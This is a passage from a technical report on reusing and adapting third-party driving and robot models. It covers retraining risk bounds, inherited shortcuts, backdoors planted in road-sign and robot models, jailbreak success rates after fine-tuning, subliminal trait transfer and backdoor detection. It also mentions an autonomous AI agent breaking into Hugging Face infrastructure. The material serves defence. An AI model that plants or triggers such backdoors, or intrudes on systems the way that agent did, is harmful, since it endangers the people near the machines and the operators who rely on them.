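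But much of a safety case does not depend on the weights. This includes the list of hazards, the requirement to find a pedestrian at 50 metres, the hidden test images with their checked labels, the library of scenarios and the truck's braking distance. These parts also account for most of the cost. Rerunning finished tests is fairly cheap. Alpamayo 1.5 took about an hour and a half to run the 32 simulated scenes on eight processors, so all 913 scenes would take about two days at that pace. An operator that keeps the tests and redoes the scores saves most of the money without having to predict what retraining does. It should compare results scene by scene as well as on average, since the distilled model above had the same pass rate as its parent but a different mix of failures.

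There are limits even to keeping the tests. If a team retrains, looks at the hidden test results and retrains again, the model gradually adapts to those tests, and the team needs fresh ones. Small risks also add up over many rounds of retraining. If the chance of a physical safety violation in round *k* is at most δ_k, then *Who Improves the Robot?* gives this limit for *K* rounds:

$$\Pr(\text{any violation}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

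A limit of 0.1% per round allows up to 1.2% over a year of monthly retraining. This total holds only if the operator calculated each round's limit for the model it was then running, rather than carrying the limit over from an earlier version.

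## Checking a received model for hidden faults

Comparing the supplier's system with the recipient's shows where the supplier's test results may no longer apply. It cannot reveal a fault in the weights that would also cause failures on the supplier's system but that nobody tested for. There are four main kinds of these inherited faults. The model may have learned a shortcut, a rule that worked in its training data for the wrong reason. It may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Someone may have planted a backdoor. A model made by distillation may also have picked up traits of the larger model that nobody meant to pass on.

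### Why clean fine-tuning leaves faults behind

An operator might expect fine-tuning on its own carefully checked recordings to remove such faults. Often it does not, and the training formula shows why. Take a neuron, one of the many small units in a network, which passes on a number *a*. If that number reaches an output *y* through a weight *w*, the loss depends on the weight like this:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot a$$

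Training changes the weight in proportion to this product, so the weight stays the same if either factor is zero. The number *a* is zero when nothing in the operator's recordings activates the neuron, as with a neuron that responds only to a backdoor's trigger. The other factor is close to zero when the model already answers correctly on those recordings, even if it does so through a shortcut.

Fine-tuning also changes some parts of a network far more than others. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of a vision-language-action model before and after clean fine-tuning on several sets of robot tasks. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that take in the arm's position and output movements, presumably because the base model already processed images and language well enough and mostly had to learn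 how a particular arm moves.

Some operators restrict the changes on purpose to save computing. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, they freeze an original weight matrix *W*₀ and train only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank, *r*, sets how thin the matrices are, and α scales the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The sum still includes everything the supplier's training put into *W*₀.

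### Shortcuts

Robots usually learn from recordings of people guiding them through tasks. If one laboratory films every "open the drawer" task from the left and another films every "pick up the can" task from the right, the camera angle predicts the task as well as the instruction does. A model can then score perfectly on these recordings while ignoring the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings that suppliers use to train general robot models. Each dataset in the pool varies little, and the datasets have little visual overlap with one another. In a simulated test, they told three models trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the pool from the spoon task.

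They measured the link between viewpoint and task on a scale from 0, where the viewpoint says nothing about the task, to 1, where it gives the task away. For two sets of recordings that have no task and no viewpoint in common, the link is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints inside each set, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per set, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per set, each of the four terms is 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third. It doesn't disappear, because the viewpoint still reveals which set a recording came from. The formula also assumes that each set shows every one of its tasks from every one of its viewpoints. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, a small model's success on new combinations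 fell to zero.

They then tried it on a real arm with π0, the base model from Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned the model on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then tested each task from the other viewpoint. The model succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong task. After they added recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the mix-ups stopped. Artificially generated views from the other camera raised success from 20% to 55%.

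Fine-tuning created the shortcut in that experiment, so operators can add faults to a good base model. An inherited shortcut survives in much the same way. If an operator records with one fixed camera, the recordings never contradict what the model learned about camera angles. A driving model can carry traces of its original camera rig for the same reason. The real-robot tests were small, and Xing and colleagues did not establish which shortcuts the large models rely on most. But their repair took little effort, and it worked on a fault they had already identified.

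### Weakness to adversarial inputs

A model can be weak to adversarial inputs even if its supplier did nothing wrong. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, compare such weaknesses to bugs in an honest model, and note that some alterations to inputs fool models of several different designs. Clean fine-tuning data contains no altered inputs, so training on it does not directly correct the errors they cause.

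The clearest measurements come from language models. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several question-and-answer datasets, then ran three automated attacks that search for prompts that make a model produce harmful text. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on average against the original model. After fine-tuning, they succeeded 20.0% of the time with engineering data, 20.4% with general instructions, and 21.7% with legal or cybersecurity data. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed.

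The increases are too small to mean much. The success rates for the individual attacks are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 prompts, so the largest average increase would be only two or three prompts. It is safer to conclude that ordinary fine-tuning did not repair the weakness and that ordinary benchmarks did not reveal it. Only training on harmful answers made a large difference, raising the attack success rate to 42.5% with one dataset and 61.7% with another. It is unclear whether a driving model would behave the same way, but an operator should not count on fine-tuning to make a driving model more robust.

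### Planted backdoors

*BadNets* reports the oldest well-known experiment on inherited backdoors, which planted a fault in a detector for US road signs. On ordinary signs, the faulty detector was right 86.4% of the time, against 90.0% for a detector without the fault. With the trigger present, the faulty detector was right 1.3% of the time.

The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting user adapting the tampered US network to Swedish signs. They kept the image-processing layers and retrained the last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, and did the same with an honest US network for comparison. On ordinary Swedish signs the tampered network scored 74.9% and the honest one 72.7%, so an operator choosing by test score would have picked the tampered one. With the trigger present, the honest network scored 70.2% and the tampered one 61.6%. Retraining had greatly weakened the fault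 but not removed it. The strongest version of the fault lowered the triggered score to 30.8%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary signs to 59.4%, which a careful operator would notice.

The equation above probably explains what survived retraining. The US network contained neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and these also fired in the Swedish network. Clean Swedish signs never activated them, so nothing in the retraining data would have changed how the new layers used them.

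Researchers have since run the same kind of test on robot models, with mixed results. *BadVLA* (2025) reported that a fault planted in a vision-language-action model worked about 97% of the time and withstood fine-tuning. But when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with this fault on clean data, the fault's score fell to 31.7% in simulation and 36.6% on a real arm, so clean fine-tuning can remove much of a backdoor. In their tests of faults in different parts of the network, the effect depended heavily on location. After clean fine-tuning, faults in the heavily updated parts scored 10.8%, faults spread through the whole network scored 42.2%, and faults in the parts that barely change scored 95.3%.

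Their headline result on a real arm is 79.8%, which is easy to misread as the share of trials in which the fault worked. It is a composite score that rewards a fault for ruining the task when the trigger is present and for leaving performance alone otherwise. In the task of knocking an object over, the untampered model succeeded in 45% of trials with the trigger in view and 46% without it. The tampered model managed 8% and 44%, which gives

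$$\left(1 - \frac{8}{45}\right) \times \frac{44}{46} \approx 0.79$$

Averaged over three tasks, the tampered model succeeded 28.3% of the time without the trigger, and the untampered one 29.3%. With the trigger in view, the tampered model's success rate fell to about 5%. Because the arm already failed about seven times in ten, its operator would have little reason to suspect tampering. The simulated tests are closer to a product that somebody would deploy, since the tampered model normally succeeded 95% of the time in them. With the trigger in view, that fell to about 3%.

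These scores count failures to complete a task, which on a production line might mean only a stoppage, but worse outcomes are possible. In a demonstration in *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in robot models, an arm told to put a carrot in a pot instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

### Traits that pass through distillation

A distilled model tends to copy its teacher's mistakes. A developer who spots these mistakes in the training scenes can remove those scenes.

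In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a stranger way for traits to pass between language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and extends it. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it only to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a copy of the same base model on the rest. After this training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal, even though the filtering removed every visible sign of the trait.

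The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used wolves as one of their test animals, and the untrained student mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers. Fine-tuning on the numbers raised this to as much as 50.4% when training and test both opened with the model's default instructions. When the test left those instructions out, the rate was 12.9%. When training and test both opened with instructions that named ChatGPT instead, it reached 97.9%. The effect rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

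This is probably a minor worry for an operator that receives a distilled driving or robot model. Developers who distil a smaller model usually train all of its weights, and the effect vanished under that condition. None of these experiments involved a model that moves a machine, either. A much bigger concern is that the student will simply copy the teacher's mistakes. The cat experiment is still a reason not to treat filtered distillation data as proof that a student has no hidden faults.

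### What an operator can check before adopting a model

No single check covers all four kinds of fault, and most of them need something from the supplier.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses | What the supplier must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and integrity records | A file that somebody changed after release | Any fault already present at release | A signed fingerprint of the weights, and a list of the models they came from |
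| Training-data documentation | Gaps, and accidental links such as one camera per task | Faults that the supplier hides or does not know about | Counts of recordings by place, camera, conditions and task |
| Stress tests with one factor changed at a time | Shortcuts based on factors the operator thinks of | Faults that need an unusual combination, and backdoors with an unknown trigger | A copy that the operator may run as often as it likes |
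| Comparison with an independently trained model | Mistakes that only one of the models makes | Mistakes that both make | Enough about the model's ancestry to find an unrelated one |
| Backdoor detection | Some planted faults and some accidental ones | Many faults in large models, and faults built to evade the check | The weights themselves, and preferably some models known to be clean |

The easiest check is to compare a model file's cryptographic fingerprint with an earlier record. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the file, and it changes if even one weight changes. In July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the site from which many developers download models. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. An operator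 that had recorded its model's fingerprint before July could check that model for itself.

A model file can be bad even if the record that comes with it looks honest. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that ordinary origin checks don't cover the risks created by changing weights after training, and that developers may deploy a model without ever inspecting how it behaves.

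Documentation of the training data is most useful for finding shortcuts. A supplier that won't share its recordings, such as NVIDIA with Alpamayo 2 Super, could still publish a table that counts them by camera and task. An operator could then see, for example, that every reversing manoeuvre came from one depot, and could easily calculate the link that Xing and colleagues define.

To stress-test a model, the operator starts with a scene it handles well and changes one thing at a time, such as the camera, background, lighting or object. With ten factors and three settings for each, this takes 21 scenes, while testing every combination would take 59,049. Testers should record how the machine fails as well as how often, because a robot that attempts the right task clumsily has a different problem from one that performs the wrong task smoothly. In Xing and colleagues' simulations, more varied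 data first stopped models from doing the wrong task and only later taught them the right one, so the success rate stayed at zero even as the models began to rely less on the shortcut.

An operator can check a received model without labels by running it and a second model on the same recordings and sending the cases where they disagree to a person. If two detectors disagree on 2% of 100,000 frames, people review 2,000 frames. Comparing average scores is not enough, as the Swedish sign detectors showed. The second model can be worse overall than the received one, so an old in-house detector may work well, but the two must not share a base model or a teacher.

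### How good backdoor detection is

The largest test of backdoor detection so far was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best with a set of reference models and gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing. The programme covered image, text, game-playing and cybersecurity models, and methods that worked in one area often failed in another until teams reworked them.

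In one round on language models, four detectors separated clean and tampered models perfectly. The testers then tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, switching to less reliable backdoors made little difference.

More recent tools also have mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner for language models, which found 36 of 41 tampered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner relies on models having memorised their triggers and reproducing them in freely generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched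 Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of that premise on another backdoored model. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but the method failed against an attacker who knew about it.

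None of these language-model tools transfers directly to a model that outputs steering angles, because such a model may have no text to sample. *TMT* is closer to what a robot operator needs, since it checks for a backdoor while the robot is working. Such a check can help only after the trigger appears, so it has to be fast enough to stop the robot's arm.

If a detector finds a fault, the operator should usually reject the model or go back to an earlier version. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a fault completely without harming ordinary performance. Zhou and colleagues tried three simple defences against their fault, including resetting up to a fifth of the network's modules, but the fault's score never fell below 87%.

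### Tampering or accident

On present evidence, accidental faults are far more likely than deliberate ones. All three general robot models that Xing and colleagues tested in simulation had a shortcut, while Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being found in the wild. Their programme had run detectors on models from public repositories without identifying any coordinated attack. Attackers had used cruder methods, such as model files that carried malicious code. An operator can guard against such files by accepting only formats that hold numbers and no executable code.

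This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the detectors would miss a well-hidden backdoor, especially in a large model. Insiders can also tamper with models. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model there. Still, tampering is probably much less common than shortcuts.

If tampering is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one shared model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 tampered ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right. If a model passed the scan, its chance of having a backdoor would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,900. False alarms may still be useful to an operator. TrojAI's testers found that clean models sometimes set off detectors because they had learned something that behaves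 like a planted trigger, such as a link between cows and grass.

A warehouse or haulage company should spend most of its effort on stress tests and data documentation, and treat a fingerprint check as routine. An armed force has more reason to pay for backdoor detection. Its enemies have the motive and skill to tamper, and they can choose when to use a backdoor, possibly against every drone that runs the model, whereas an accidental fault causes failures at more or less random moments. Since a clean scan of a large model is weak evidence that it has no backdoor, an armed force should also keep a way to stop its machines that doesn't depend on the shared weights.

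## Adapting a driving model to a new vehicle and city

Once checks have shown where a received model is likely to fail, the operator has to change the model, or the software around it, until it works on the operator's cars, preferably without labelling a new training set. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from Toyota's North American research arm and the University of North Texas, gives the most detailed public account of doing this for driving. Its method, Released-to-Real, adapts other groups' published driving models to cars with different cameras in a different city.

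The team adapted detectors and planners separately. A planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. To evaluate published planners in the new city, the team recorded 13.2 km of downtown driving and scored 13 planners on streets set aside for testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planners scored between 0.646 and 0.782, and the human driver scored 0.913. The most frequent failure was driving into the stopped car ahead as a queue began to move. Nine of the planners did this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

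### Finding the assumption that failed

A published model carries assumptions from its training data, the cameras that recorded the data, and the way its developers converted its outputs into movement. A new car in a new city usually violates several of these assumptions at once, so a low score does not show which one caused it. Zhu and colleagues look for the cause by changing one input while keeping the scene and the weights fixed, then correct only the part that responded.

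One of these tests concerned parked vehicles. A detector that had learned from two images a second was running on cameras that delivered ten, and it gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres a second. When the team let it update its estimates only twice a second, the false movement disappeared. When they gave it two images a second but stamped them as a tenth of a second apart, the movement came back, at 1.90 metres a second. The detector was therefore misjudging time, and the images were not at fault. It revises a vehicle's speed *v* by dividing the change in its estimated position, δ, by the time between updates, Δ:

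$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

A position error of 5 centimetres adds 0.1 metres a second to the calculated speed if the updates are half a second apart, but 0.5 metres a second if they are a tenth of a second apart.

### Correcting the detector without retraining it

The team measured detectors by vehicle mean average precision (mAP). A detector gives each of its detections a confidence score. If the operator accepts only the most confident ones, precision is high and recall is low, and accepting more of them usually raises recall at the cost of precision. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve that this trade-off traces, where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*:

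$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\, dr$$

A detection counts as correct if its centre, seen from above, lies within a set distance of the real vehicle's centre. Zhu and colleagues averaged the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and a perfect detector scores 1.

A detector trained on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from a car with six cameras, scored 0.041 on a car with a different set of five cameras, which is close to useless. The detector had the correct calibration, meaning the position, angle and lens of every camera, but its design does not use the calibration to decide where in an image to look. Three corrections raised the score to 0.420 without changing any weights or requiring labels.

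Most of the nuScenes cameras have a field of view of about 70 degrees, and the new ones about 88. In images of equal width, the wider lens makes a car look about 27% smaller, so a model that judges distance by size would place it more than a third too far away. The team therefore began by re-rendering each new image as the nuScenes camera in the same position would have shown it. This raised the score from 0.041 to 0.200, but the narrower image leaves out part of what the new camera sees.

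The spatial correction adjusted for camera height. To isolate the effect of position, the team fed the detector images with no content, such as random noise, and examined its internal signals. They found a pattern that depended mainly on the image row, as if the detector had learned that a given row means a given distance. The new cameras sat about 0.2 metres higher, so the same row corresponded to a different distance. To compensate, the team stretched the pattern below the horizon by the ratio of the two camera heights. On a car with one camera, the detector placed nearby vehicles at 92% of their true distance before the correction and 95% after it. On the five-camera car, the score rose only from 0.200 to 0.207.

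Timing mattered most. The detector keeps a memory of recent images and had learned to refresh it every half second. At ten images a second, the memory covered too short a time. The team then let the detector read its memory at every image but use only entries half a second apart, as in training, and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.420.

The image correction thus accounts for about 42% of the total gain, the spatial correction for 2% and the timing correction for 56%. These shares depend on the order in which the team added the corrections, and they differ between designs. A second detector, which does use the calibration to find the right part of each image, started with a much higher score. It gained most from the timing correction on the four- and five-camera cars, but most from the height correction on the one-camera car. An operator can therefore reuse the tests on another model but can't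 assume the same fixes will work best.

Better detection improved driving, at least in simulation. The team passed the corrected detector's output to a simple rule-based planner and ran 16-second drives. The planner succeeded in 79.9% of them, up from 71.4% with the uncorrected detector, and its collision rate fell from 25.8% to 15.2%. With perfect detections, its success rate would have been 89.7% and its collision rate 6.9%, so the corrections closed about half the gap between the uncorrected detector and a perfect one.

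The evidence on pedestrians is much weaker than on vehicles, because the recordings from the five-camera car contain 9,676 labelled vehicle boxes but only 293 pedestrian boxes. Zhu and colleagues also corrected a third detector, the one in the car's own driving software, and its best version scored 0.481 for vehicles and 0.271 for pedestrians. A city operator would want much more pedestrian data before relying on it.

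### A planner that scored better and crashed more

For planning, the team took a published planner that uses the front camera and the car's own motion. They first followed the conventional recipe. They fine-tuned the planner to imitate the recorded human driver, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes many paths and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score judges one planned path of four seconds from a recorded starting point. In its basic form it is

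$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC drops when the car causes a collision, and DAC drops when it leaves the road. Either failure can reduce the whole score to zero. EP rewards progress, TTC rewards keeping a safe time margin to other vehicles, and C rewards comfort. Zhu and colleagues used an extended version of the score that also covers traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

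They then tested each version in closed loop, inside a model that generates the video the car's cameras would record as it moves. A run failed if the car caused a collision, left the road, broke a traffic rule or stalled.

| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
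| After imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then training on the usual score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then training in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then the team's repair | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The conventional recipe had the best open-loop score in the table but the worst closed-loop success, so an operator who chose by open-loop score alone would have deployed the most dangerous version.

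The team traced this to a small error in speed. They kept the camera images fixed, varied the car's current speed, and measured how much the planned speed over the first half second exceeded it. The excess was 0.18 metres a second for the published planner, 0.64 after imitation, and 0.70 after training on the score. The car follows only this first half second before it plans again, so each new plan starts from the higher speed. If nothing slowed the car, seven new plans that each added 0.70 metres a second would make it almost 5 metres a second (18 km/h) faster within four seconds.

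The speed error has little effect on the score. When the team made the first half second of 300 recorded human paths 1 metre a second faster and left the rest unchanged, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. Most of the speed error arose during imitation, and training on the score did not correct it. The error may not fully explain the collisions, though, because training on the score raised them from 7.8% to 12.2% while the error barely grew.

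A planner trained by imitation can also learn a shortcut. In a recording, the car's acceleration already shows whether the driver has started to brake, so the planner can learn to brake because the car is braking and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. The team found this by changing only the acceleration input. In training, they then set that input to zero for half of the examples and added noise to it in the rest.

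Their repair, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning, lets the planner experience the results of its own speed errors. Training still uses the recorded images, but after each half second the planner receives the speed and position that its own plan would have produced. Training rewards the driving that results, and not the full path the planner proposed:

$$R = R_{\text{exec}} \times (0.5 + 0.5\, R_{\text{hum}})$$

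*R*_exec is the usual score, applied to the executed motion. *R*_hum is 1 if the speed change in the first half second is safe and within 1 metre a second of the range for human drivers in similar conditions, and it falls to 0 as the distance from that range grows from 1 to 2 metres a second. After this training the speed error was −0.07 metres a second, and closed-loop success was 95.2%.

Scoring the executed motion produced nearly all of the improvement, with 94.4% success even without the human anchor. Imitation was still necessary, because the same repair on the published planner reached only 84.8% and left the car stalling in 14.1% of runs. Training in generated video worked about as well as the repair, with 93.0% success, but each practice run took 17 seconds of computing instead of 0.9. Recorded images are good enough here because the car does not get far from the human driver's position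 within a few seconds.

Training on the usual score may not always do damage. When the team repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, a public set of driving scenes, that training raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% after imitation to 89.6%, and the team's own repair reached 90.9%. An operator cannot tell in advance whether training on the usual score will help or hurt, so it has to run the closed-loop test.

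### What the 95.2% rests on

All the new-city data come from one 51-minute drive that included 10 junctions with traffic lights and 50 stop signs. The average speed was about 16 km/h, so the results don't show how the model would perform on motorways, and a single drive can include little variety in weather or light. The team used different streets for training and testing, but all of them are in the same downtown.

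The closed-loop test consists of 90 events of four seconds each, or six minutes of driving. The team chose 45 of them because the published planner had failed there in open loop, and 45 from the same types of scene where it had not. The success rates therefore describe difficult moments, not ordinary driving. The published planner failed in 16 events and the repaired one in about four, averaged over three training runs. The sample is too small to separate 95.2% from 93.0% with any confidence. Because the published planner failed in only 16 events in closed loop, at least 29 of the 45 that it had failed in open loop went well, so open-loop failure predicts a crash only loosely.

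Generated video is another source of doubt, so the team checked it in two ways. The recorded human path completed all 90 events in the simulation, and the planner made the same decision to go or stop on 99% of real images and their generated counterparts. This is good evidence that the video doesn't cause failures by itself. But the other road users followed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so no driver braked for it or refused to let it in. The simulation also lasted only four seconds, the length of a single planned path, so errors that build up more slowly would not appear.

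Zhu and colleagues report no trial in which the adapted planner steered a real car. The corrected detector runs in their vehicle's software, and a sensible next step would be to run the planner there too while a human drives, and log every moment when the planner and the driver disagree.

The method also leaves out the car's weight, brakes and steering, so the operator still needs to test its own vehicle's dynamics on a track. *MVAdapt* (2026) notes that most research on models that drive directly from sensor data assumes the vehicle stays the same.

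### How far open-loop scores can be trusted

The Toyota result is an example of a general problem. Recordings contain only the situations a human driver reached, while a planner on the road gets into others. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop measures often penalize a sensible path merely because the recorded driver chose another, and that closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and simulator that recordings do not contain.

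The simplest open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, is nearly useless for choosing a planner. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bosch, found no significant relationship between this distance and closed-loop driving across seven planners. The usual open-loop score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 between its ranking of eight planners and the closed-loop ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The planners that ranked differently on the two were mostly cautious ones. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third on the score but fifth in closed loop, because the closed-loop test penalises a car that drives too slowly.

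The 0.90 correlation does not contradict the Toyota result, because it comes from eight planners of very different quality. Their closed-loop scores range from 46 to 89 out of 100, so almost any sensible measure would put them roughly in order. An operator usually has to compare two versions of one planner, the newer of which has trained on the score itself. A higher score can then accompany worse driving, as it did for the published planner DiffusionDrive. Its second version beat the first on the usual score, by 0.909 to 0.881. In a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts to the car, reported in *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the second version scored 31.9 out of 100 and the first 45.3. In the Toyota team's downtown, the second version came last of the 13 planners, even in open loop.

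Zhao and colleagues also found that open-loop and closed-loop results matched much less closely once a simulation ran longer than the planner's own path. The smaller cause was unfamiliar images, and adaptation can largely undo the harm they do. The larger cause was that training rewards a complete path, although the car executes only the start of it. The researchers reduced the damage without retraining by choosing more carefully among the paths the planner proposes and by keeping the previous plan unless a new one was clearly better. With reactive traffic, this raised the first DiffusionDrive model's score from 45.3 to 62.7.

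The controller that turns a planned path into movement can reverse a test result. The Toyota group had shown this two months before Released-to-Real, in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested planners before and after training on a score, both with a simulated steering and speed controller, which smooths out abrupt requests, and with the car moved exactly along the path. For a planner called Qwen-Drive, training cut the number of runs that left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller but raised it from 26 to 111 without it, out of 288. Most of the trained planner's paths had the car slowing down later, but each new plan raised the near-term speed again. Two of the five planners improved under both methods, so the reversal is common but not inevitable.

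An operator should therefore run closed-loop tests with its own car's controller. It should also not expect too much from any learned planner in hard cases. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why leading models fail at simple turns, cites a test on 28 kinds of dangerous event in which the best of 20 learned planners succeeded 62% of the time, while a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time.

### Retraining for many camera layouts

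Released-to-Real suits an operator that has the weights, a car fairly similar to the source car and little data. It also needs the source cameras' calibration, which a supplier can easily provide but may not publish. Zhu and colleagues lacked this calibration for the detector in their own driving software, so they had to set one of the corrections by trial on one car before reusing it on another.

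The main alternative for perception is to retrain the detector so that it copes with many camera layouts. *CoIn3D* (2026) does this with images synthesised from other viewpoints. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches by moving detectors from nuScenes to recordings by Waymo, whose cameras sit 0.75 metres higher. For the same type of detector, their correction method scored slightly higher than retraining, at 0.317 against 0.309, on a combined measure that includes how accurately the detector estimates each vehicle's size and heading. On mAP alone the retrained detector led by 0.200 to 0.164, so it was better at finding the vehicles. The best retrained detector of any type reached 0.381 on Waymo, and the best corrected one 0.346. On recordings by Lyft, whose cameras resemble those of nuScenes, a corrected detector reached 0.500 and the best retrained one 0.375, although the two had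 different designs.

Retraining is therefore the better choice when the camera layout differs a lot, as on a truck with cameras 3 metres above the ground, or when one supplier can spread the cost over many types of vehicle. An operator can estimate the difficulty beforehand. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical simulated scenes through different camera layouts and found that the distance between layouts, computed from calibration data alone, closely tracked the loss of accuracy.

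### Adapting to a country

Correcting for camera differences does not change driving habits that a model learned in another country. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example in which a planner trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also drove on the left in a simulation of Boston. Three of the four cars it controlled collided, and none reached its destination. After the planner was adapted to Boston, all four cars reached their destinations.

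Some models work in a new city without adaptation. The planner in *TerraZero* (2026) learned by driving against copies of itself on simulated road maps. A version trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one trained on Singapore's maps scored 0.748. The paper attributes this result to varied vehicle dynamics in training and rewards for progress along whatever lanes the road has. If that is right, the supplier's training method determines whether a planner learns to follow lanes in general or to keep to one side of the road.

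Mirrored images can help camera-based steering models adapt to left-hand driving. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) trained models on mirrored American recordings and then fine-tuned them on real left-hand driving. Steering error was 15.8% lower for one model and 7.2% lower for another than when the American versions were fine-tuned directly. Mirrored data alone misled the models, presumably in part because signs and lettering are reversed. These are open-loop errors, which have the weaknesses described above.

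A supplier's tests at home still have some value abroad. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) fixed its predictions before computing any results from right-hand-drive scenes, and found that ranking planners by how close they came to pedestrians gave much the same order on both sides of the road. The sizes of the margins did not carry over. A buyer could use foreign results to choose between two planners, but would have to measure the margin locally.

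Local driving customs are harder to adapt to than the side of the road. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) proposes fine-tuning in two stages. People in each country would rate possible paths in many scenes from 0 to 1, and a reward model would learn to predict their ratings. Developers would first use the reward model to fine-tune a general driving model for that country, then adapt the national model to each type of vehicle and its sensors. Raters would only have to recognise good driving, which is easier than writing down every law and custom, and several manufacturers could share one country's reward model.

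This concept has not yet been tested in experiments. Ullrich and colleagues leave open how many ratings a country would need, who would pay, and whether skills would transfer to heavy vehicles. The Toyota results also suggest that if people rate complete paths, the reward model will probably miss small speed errors at the start, as the usual score does. Raters should therefore watch the driving that results from repeated planning. With that change, country-specific rewards look like the best option for a manufacturer with many cars in a country whose driving culture differs from the source country's. A small operator would do better to imitate local drivers and then apply something like the Toyota repair.

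### When the weights cannot change or do not fit

An operator that may run a model but not retrain it can still build software around it. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left four driving models frozen and added separate skills for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles, along with software that decides when a skill takes over the steering or speed. On simulated routes not used in development, one model's driving score rose from 25 to 52 out of 100 and another's from 22 to 47. These gains are large, but they come only from a simulator with game-like graphics, and the operator takes on a good deal of extra software that needs its own tests.

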